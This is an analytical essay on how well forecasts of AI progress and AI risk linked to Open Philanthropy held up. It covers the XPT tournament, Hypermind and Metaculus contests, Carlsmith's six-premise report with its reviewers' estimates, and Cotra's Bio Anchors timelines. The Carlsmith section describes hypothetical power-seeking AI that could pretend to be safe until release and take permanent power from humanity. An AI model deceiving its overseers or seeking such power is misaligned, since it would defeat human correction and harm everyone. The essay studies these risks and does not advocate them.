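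Some teams thought that costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, or that companies would soon stop spending so freely. One suggested that researchers had just been "showing off". These were reasonable guesses in 2022. Hadshar put the forecasts into Epoch's model for estimating when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch's own inputs gave a median of 2036, the experts' gave 2052, and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Spending growth accounted for the largest part of the difference.

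Even that model made the superforecasters look less sceptical than they were. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave only 3.75% in FRI's survey after the tournament. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters must have had other reasons for expecting a long wait, so correcting their spending forecasts alone would not have brought their timelines into line with Epoch's.

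Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. One reason is that both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change therefore helped the superforecasters on climate technology and hurt them on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that existing trends would continue.

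The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. But 38 questions, several of them closely related, measure forecasting skill only roughly, which would make a real correlation harder to detect. So the result doesn't lend much support to either the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, and it doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to estimating that risk.

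FRI did this scoring while receiving general support from Open Philanthropy, and a funder worried about AI might well have welcomed the findings. But the potential for bias is small because the forecasts dated from 2022 and the test results were public.

### Why the misses damage timelines more than risk estimates

The benchmark results are direct evidence that AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected. Timelines depend on the pace of improvement, so anyone who based a long timeline on these forecasts should have shortened it. Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone once it exists, which the benchmarks don't measure.

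Suppose someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if it did. Their estimate of the risk would be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If rapid progress then convinced them that AGI was certain to arrive, their estimate would rise fivefold to 2%. It would rise further only if they also came to think AGI was more dangerous.

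In the 2023 debate, views on when powerful AI would arrive may explain little of the disagreement about risk. Dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of powerful AI by 2100 puts the risk if powerful AI arrives at about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned participants (20 / 0.88). These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions. But the second is about 170 times the first, so an unexpected arrival date could not remove most of the disagreement.

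Faster progress has some bearing on the danger because it leaves less time to make AI systems safe. It also counts against the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which was one reason the sceptics thought rapid extinction unlikely. Forecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later may not be able to reliably tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% one. That is a reason to trust the 0.38% estimate less, but it doesn't show what the right number is.

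The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. Even if the experts clearly did better, that would mostly be further evidence about timelines.

### Forecasts that Open Philanthropy bought

Open Philanthropy paid for another set of forecasts that turned out too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a $147,180 contract in March 2021 for forecasts of AI development. It doesn't name Steinhardt, but the date and subject fit his account that Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts.

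In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the forecasts with the results. When the contest began, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the true figure was 50.3%, about the level they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. But they overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

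The MATH result was partly bad luck, since the record score came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. That forecast had no such limit, and the 2022 score was already around its 75th percentile for 2026.

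A year later the Hypermind forecasters did better on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. Steinhardt was grading his own forecasts, though he had published them and his reasoning in advance. The XPT had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he had to judge its participants partly by how plausible their forecasts looked to the Metaculus crowd. In FRI's later scoring, the experts were also closer than the superforecasters on both tests.

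Open Philanthropy had also commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions for the funder and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto pointed out that some of those measures had little to do with AI progress, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

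Open Philanthropy's funding is a poor explanation for these errors. Hypermind's forecasters could win money by being accurate, and the Metaculus forecasters overestimated some things and underestimated others in the same project. XPT superforecasters, whose prizes came from other donors, made much the same mistake about benchmarks. More likely, many people who were good at forecasting other subjects had not understood how quickly language models were improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment in support of more tournaments on AI questions that resolve within two years, so that forecasters can learn from such mistakes sooner.

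Some later forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters slightly overestimated AI's score on one programming test and underestimated it on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. These results show that forecasters don't always underestimate AI's benchmark scores, but they don't prove that any individual had improved, because the participants may have known more about AI than the XPT's superforecasters.

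### FRI's later studies of biology and AI

FRI also published a more worrying result in 2025. For the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

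It is unclear who paid for the survey, but Open Philanthropy had been one of FRI's main supporters since 2022, so the link is at least general support. FRI, known for one of the lowest estimates of AI risk, went on to publish a substantial estimate of a different AI danger. The experts' high numbers are consistent with FRI reporting what its participants think, but also with FRI having learned what its funder was worried about.

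The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a later exercise, superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Active Site, a research group, ran the trial in 2025 to measure whether access to language models improved people's practical skills in a biology laboratory. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

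Their estimates also moved much closer together, which had not happened in the 2023 debate. One likely reason is that they now had experimental results to discuss, the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of them may have moved towards the group. The question was also about an outbreak in the next few years, which people may find easier to agree on than extinction by 2100.

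### The expert panel in 2026

Open Philanthropy gave FRI another $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. This became the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. In LEAP's fifth round, published on 23 February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033.

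This time the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of them thought an early AI win on the benchmark would mean little. The test has many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where a machine can look up more information than a person, and it compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in playing down the result, but the objections came mostly from the participants themselves.

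By July 2026 the superforecasters' date looked more accurate than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where looking up data helps less. AI had not clearly beaten the superforecasters overall, and FRI planned to collect new human forecasts that autumn because the comparison with those from 2024 was becoming less reliable.

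The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or they may understand forecasting better than they understand mathematical AI. Either way, they do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do, so their long timelines in 2022 are not a reliable guide to what superforecasters think now.

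## Carlsmith's 5% estimate and its reviewers

Carlsmith's 5% is the low estimate most closely tied to Open Philanthropy, because he worked there, but he soon decided it was too low. The organisation also asked outsiders for their estimates. Those in twelve published reviews ranged from one in five million to more than three in four, and a panel of superforecasters estimated 1%.

### The six premises

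The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
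| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
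| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith based the first figure on a forecast of AI progress that he did not set out in the report. He drew on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and invited readers to substitute their own number. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled can multiply his other four figures and get about 10% instead of 5%.

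His main doubt about the second premise was that companies might not need AI systems that plan for themselves, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work.

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. They can test it, limit its abilities and watch it. A system could pretend to be safe until its release, but only if it cared about being released and nobody noticed. But developers might misjudge a profitable system, or release it knowing the danger because a competitor would otherwise release one first.

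For the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to give some warning before a trillion-dollar disaster. Such a disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent it. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and expected the least careful developers to pressure the rest. He thought humanity would have a better than even chance of regaining control even after such a disaster. He admitted he had not thought much about the last premise.

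The 5% estimate is much less precise than the multiplication makes it look. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises. With his lowest and highest plausible inputs, the estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith also worried that the people around him might have skewed his estimate. Most of those he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues "heavily selected for being concerned", and he included himself in that group because he had chosen to work on the subject at Open Philanthropy. Critics who think the funder surrounds itself with worried people are therefore raising a concern that he had already raised and tried to allow for in his probabilities. Readers can't tell from the report whether he corrected too little or too much.

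### Why he raised the estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he explained that he had noticed a problem soon after releasing the report. If such systems had a 65% chance of existing by 2070 and the overall risk was 5%, the risk once they existed was only 5/65, or about 8%. This implied that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he imagined being in that position, he expected to be much more frightened.

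Carlsmith based this argument on how he expected to feel, and he considered an obvious objection. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepted that the choice was a matter of judgement, but he trusted his future self more because he would have seen the technology by then.

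Carlsmith also admitted that the jump looked inconsistent. A present estimate must equal the average of possible future ones, so he should have thought it at most 50% likely that his would double. It more than doubled within about a year. He said he might have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, or he might have been wrong in 2021, and he seemed to favour the second explanation.

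Carlsmith later raised his estimate, so 5% is a poor summary of what he believed for most of the period in dispute. The change is also hard to attribute to funding alone, since Open Philanthropy employed him both when he published the 5% estimate and when he raised it.

### Whether 5% is low

Carlsmith's figure was in line with the published estimates he cited. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), he mentioned Ord's 10% by 2100 and two surveys with medians of 5%, one of which covered AI researchers in general. AI safety specialists gave higher estimates, typically about 30%, according to another commenter's summary of a survey that grew out of the discussion. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up safety research.

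A 5% chance of permanently ruining humanity's future is very high by any ordinary standard. Spread evenly from 2021 to 2070, it is about one chance in a thousand each year. The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at very roughly 0.004%, more than a thousand times lower, though extinction is a narrower outcome. Carlsmith concluded that people alive today might well see humanity permanently lose control, and he did not write the report to reassure anyone.

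One reader of the draft nevertheless objected that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none, which the reader thought was far too high. The reader asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to notice that disaster was coming. Carlsmith replied that he would be more worried if there were a large, established body of experts with models as good as those used in climate science, or people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead. He compared his position to doubting a man who has been wrong 99 times out of 100, which is reasonable even though the man may be right this time.

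The same reader suspected that effective altruists often settled on estimates between 1% and 10% because higher ones would make them look like cranks. Carlsmith answered that people can also exaggerate the risk out of caution, and that he had tried to do neither. The reader admitted not knowing whether the suspicion applied in this case. It is essentially a suspicion that the funding encouraged reassuring estimates, and the report contains little evidence for or against it.

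### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy sought reviews of the draft from people with very different opinions. It asked them in *Alignment report reviewer questions* to give rough probabilities rather than use words such as "plausible", and offered them a call or correspondence with Carlsmith while they read. Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their comments in this format. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published.

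| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | A main difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power or that people would lose it permanently |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Thinks humanity is very unlikely to lose power |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Longer timelines; thinks developers may easily train power-seeking out of systems |
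| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Longer timelines; thinks people could correct failures fairly easily |
| David Wallace | 2% | Much longer timelines |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects early warnings to prevent large failures |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | More hopeful about avoiding large failures |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks safe systems harder to build |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Thinks large failures more likely |
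| Eli Lifland | 30% | Worries about the number of developers who must all avoid disaster |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Shorter timelines; expects a poor response to warnings |
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Shorter timelines; expects an incompetent response |

Seven of the twelve reviewers' estimates were below 5% and five were above. The median was about 2.75%, so on this evidence Carlsmith was slightly more worried than a typical reviewer. But the median is a poor guide to expert opinion, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and some reviews came out well after others. The reviews are better evidence that Open Philanthropy would publish estimates far above and far below its own employee's.

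Some of the low figures also have quite different explanations. Wallace's estimate is 2% mostly because he gave the necessary systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. On his other numbers, the chance of humanity losing power if they are feasible is about 17%, roughly twice Carlsmith's. Thorstad gave the systems a 75% chance but thinks advanced AI is very unlikely to take power, and put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

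The reviewers had seen Carlsmith's probabilities, which may have pulled their own towards his. Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises. Shah, however, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that he had filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the chance of large failures. His estimate is modest evidence that the argument leads to a figure of this size without Carlsmith's numbers as a guide, though Shah was already fairly optimistic about AI.

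### The superforecasters' 1%

The other reviewers were 21 superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the exchange collapsed that November. The forecasters first answered in September, so Open Philanthropy's money is unlikely to have influenced those answers. Open Philanthropy may also have been able to see roughly what those answers were when it decided to fund the rest of the project.

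The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and some other superforecasters could challenge one another. It reopened the forecasts for a final round in May 2023. Their final medians differed from Carlsmith's original figures on every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
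| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their medians give a 42% chance that people will be able to build these systems, will have strong reasons to, and will find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith's figures give 21%. But if all three premises hold, Carlsmith's figures give a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' give 0.5%. The largest difference is over whether a very damaging failure would grow until humanity lost power, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

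They gave the last premise 40%, meaning they thought that even permanent loss of human power would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill is of limited use. But replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so this disagreement explains only a small part of the gap.

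That 0.2% is a fifth of the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%. One reason is that the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives both 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%. Some superforecasters may also have estimated the final risk directly and reached a higher number than their answers on the premises implied. The 1% is the better summary of what the group believed, and the 0.2% is mainly useful for seeing where the group disagreed with Carlsmith.

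Open Philanthropy also had them forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end or permanently limit humanity's future. They gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI out of human control by 2200 at 6%. The 1% may therefore not reflect their estimate of the whole danger, since most of it might come after 2070. The 40% is also only half the 80% they gave the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. The two definitions differ, but it is hard to say whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

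Carlsmith made small changes to the public spreadsheet of individual answers after discussing them with Good Judgment. One forecaster had entered 0.01% for several questions where Carlsmith thought a different entry, such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer, fit the written review better. He disclosed the changes, and Good Judgment published its final medians separately, which lessens the concern about an author editing a sceptical reviewer's numbers.

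### Whether six stages make the answer too low

Splitting a risk into stages may itself push the estimate down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discussed it in the report. People may be reluctant to give any premise more than, say, 90%, even when they should be nearly certain. Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%, and six at 80% gives 26%. When judging a later premise, people may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones have come true. If power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world has probably handled the problem badly so far, which makes a further failure more likely. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true.

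Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, accepted much of Carlsmith's case and called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. But like the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 debate, he thought survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. He merged several of the premises and estimated the risk at 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%.

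Lifland similarly objected that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take over, when humanity has to reach a situation in which no developer releases a system that does. For example, if ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 65%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe situation was important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as human misuse of AI.

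Garfinkel's experience is better evidence of a downward bias, because he was sceptical of the argument. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he wrote that the 0.4% implied by his answers surprised him and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of stages might have lowered the figure, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. Kokotajlo's six probabilities similarly multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall.

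Carlsmith's main defence was that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who estimates the final risk directly may forget that developers must build the systems, choose to use them and then fail to regain control. One commenter on the draft added that good forecasters often split questions in this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

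As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument using three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded each step to describe humanity avoiding the danger, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. He acknowledged that these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in six stages and had tried to keep all his numbers consistent.

Carlsmith had a better answer to the worry about missing scenarios. The last three premises have to be true in almost any catastrophe of this kind, so the missing scenarios are mainly ones in which the second or third premise is false. For instance, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, including them would only raise his estimate from 5% to 10%.

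Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that stacking probabilities can also mislead people in the opposite direction, because one low-probability stage makes the whole risk low. Suppose two premises must both hold, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 25%, but there is a three-in-four chance that at least one premise is at 10%, which puts the risk at 9% or less. Most possible worlds are therefore fairly safe, and the average is 25% only because the risk in the others is 81%.

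The number of premises probably lowered some estimates, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. Lifland and Thorstad both used all six premises, but Lifland got 30% and Thorstad got 0.00002% because they disagreed about how likely each premise was.

### Why the superforecasters hardly moved him

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' 1%. He had read their written arguments and found few of them persuasive. He was also unsure how much to trust superforecasters' numbers, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would think the risk lower than he did.

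That last reason has some merit. Suppose Carlsmith's estimate was 10% and he thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come out lower. If their low answer moved him to 9%, a high one should have moved him to 14%, since 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10. A result he had expected should therefore move him less than a surprise. But he had not written down a prediction, and could only say afterwards that he thought he would have expected a lower number. He accepted that because a high estimate would have made him more worried, a low one had to make him at least somewhat less worried.

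The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that superforecasters in the XPT badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. That does little to settle the superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith, because Good Judgment's panel gave his first premise a higher probability than he did. Its low estimate came mostly from confidence that people would stop a failing AI system before it took control.

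## Long timelines in the funder's own reports

Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff published four main forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. Two of them, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson, pointed to 2050 or later. Davidson's date was much later than most AI researchers predicted at the time, but Cotra's was not. Hers now looks about 20 years too late, mostly because she greatly underestimated how quickly AI algorithms would improve.

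### At least 10% within 20 years

The first forecast, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. AI would count as transformative if, for example, it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs at a cost similar to human wages, or do everything human scientists do in developing a technology as important as those behind the industrial revolution. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a chance of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

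Karnofsky relied mainly on long conversations with three friends who worked in AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers were listing the main problems AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, and no problem on it clearly needed decades of work. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky admitted that his friends were an unrepresentative sample and that he could not expect undocumented conversations to convince outsiders. A critic could fairly say that the funder got its founding estimate on AI from a small circle of enthusiasts, one of whom now runs Anthropic.

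Karnofsky's estimate was still cautious compared with the survey he thought most useful, published in 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky's date was 2036, for a kind of AI he considered easier to achieve. He gave the survey little weight, partly because people who answer such questions may be unusually excited about AI and partly because they seemed to answer without much thought.

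### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, Cotra tried to replace such impressions with a calculation. She asked when a developer would be able to afford enough compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) to train a transformative AI system.

Cotra first estimated how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020. An AI system learns by trial and error, so training takes more compute if the system is larger or if each attempt at a task takes longer. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a system about ten times the size of a human brain, using a separate report by Carlsmith on the brain's computing power. The length of each attempt was much harder to estimate. Labelling a photograph takes a person a second and writing a scientific paper takes months, but an AI system might learn to write papers by practising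 one sentence at a time.

Cotra therefore used several possible answers, the "anchors" of the title. Three assumed short, medium or long tasks. The others used the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, the size of the human genome, and the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The median requirements run from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for evolution, ten trillion times as many, according to passages that a commenter quotes under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

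She then estimated how soon developers could afford the compute needed. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. The cost of the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output.

Simpler numbers make the method easier to follow. Suppose that in 2020 the system needs ten billion times more compute than any developer can afford. Closing that gap takes about 33 doublings, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. If spending, the compute each dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each double every three years, together they provide one doubling a year. Developers can afford the system after 33 years, in 2053.

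Suppose that algorithms double in efficiency every year and the other assumptions stay the same. The total is then 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3 doublings a year. Closing the gap takes 33 ÷ (5/3), or about 20 years, which moves the date to 2040. The table adds a smaller and a larger gap. If all three gaps are equally likely, the middle row gives the median.

| Gap in 2020 | Algorithms double every three years | Algorithms double every year |
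|---|---|---|
| 10 million times (23 doublings) | 2043 | 2034 |
| 10 billion times (33 doublings) | 2053 | 2040 |
| 10 trillion times (43 doublings) | 2063 | 2046 |

Making the gap a thousand times larger delays the date by only ten years in the first column and six in the second. The growth rates matter at least as much as the strangest anchors, such as evolution, which readers tended to argue about.

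According to Karnofsky's summary, Cotra's full model gave transformative AI a chance of over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, she said that affordable compute was only a proxy and that the technology could come earlier or later. Karnofsky wrote in his own *Forecasting transformative AI* that it could come later if developers had the money but found no practical way to give an AI system millions of attempts at doing science.

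When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share them widely because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A year later, the leadership's view was close to the report's. Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast available and said that his own best guesses were similar.

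Karnofsky also wrote that the model seemed more likely to give dates that were too late than too early, but that he had an "intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side. This is some of the best support for Yudkowsky's belief that the funder leaned towards respectable opinions, because Karnofsky chose not to move his estimate earlier even though he suspected the model's dates were too late. His stated reason was that such a dramatic claim carries a heavy burden of proof, and many careful people would accept that reason whoever paid them.

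### Davidson's two models

In his first forecast, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Davidson deliberately ignored how well AI systems were doing. He estimated when AI would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He treated this as a goal that researchers had pursued without success since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The longer they fail, the harder the goal probably is, and so the lower the chance of success in any given year.

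In a simple version of this reasoning, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/N and researchers have failed for n years, the chance that they succeed within the next m years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m).

By 2020, AI researchers had failed for 64 years. Someone who gave the first year an even chance (N = 2) should put the chance of success by 2036 at 16/81, or 20%. But few people would have given a new field an even chance of reaching its most ambitious goal within a year. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson used the record of other ambitious research projects to choose a starting figure. He also allowed for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, since a year of AI research now includes far more work than a year in the 1950s did. His central estimates were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his median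 was after 2100.

Those figures are the longest timelines that Open Philanthropy's staff published, but they don't reliably show what Davidson or his colleagues believed. He wanted to know what someone should expect before looking at the technology. A person who then learns that AI systems can write fluent essays has good reason to expect shorter timelines.

Davidson's second model, from 2023, gave shorter timelines because, unlike Cotra's, it included the speedup from AI systems that can do part of the work of AI research before they can do all of it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson mainly asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The earlier example needed 33 doublings at one a year. If AI doubles the pace of progress after 21 years, the remaining 12 doublings take six years instead of 12, and the date moves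 from 2053 to 2047.

### How the staff revised their forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to 35%. The main reason was that she no longer thought a system would have to do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks.

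| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least 10% | Not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | Over 10% | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | About 8% | After 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | At least 10% | 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | About 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | | About 2043 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Over 50% | About 2031 |

The rows don't all refer to the same kind of AI. Davidson's 2021 report uses the most demanding definition, which partly explains why its forecast differs from the others.

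Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, publicly shortened her timeline to 18 years almost four months before ChatGPT's release. Her revision partly meets Yudkowsky's demand for evidence from before the release. He also asked for evidence that grantmakers acted on the shorter timeline, which her revision does not provide.

Karnofsky changed his forecast much more, moving his median 29 years closer in the four years to December 2025. In his 2021 forecast, quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he said he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40–50%, but would struggle to understand anyone who put it above 50%. He now puts it above 50% himself. He had been too sure of which opinions were reasonable, which is a more serious mistake than having the wrong median.

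### What Cotra got wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had been right that AI would advance mainly through more compute, and fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figures put the improvement at 200%. The comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which found that Cotra and Davidson had expected compute and algorithmic efficiency combined to grow 3.6-fold a year, when the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and about 140,000-fold growth.

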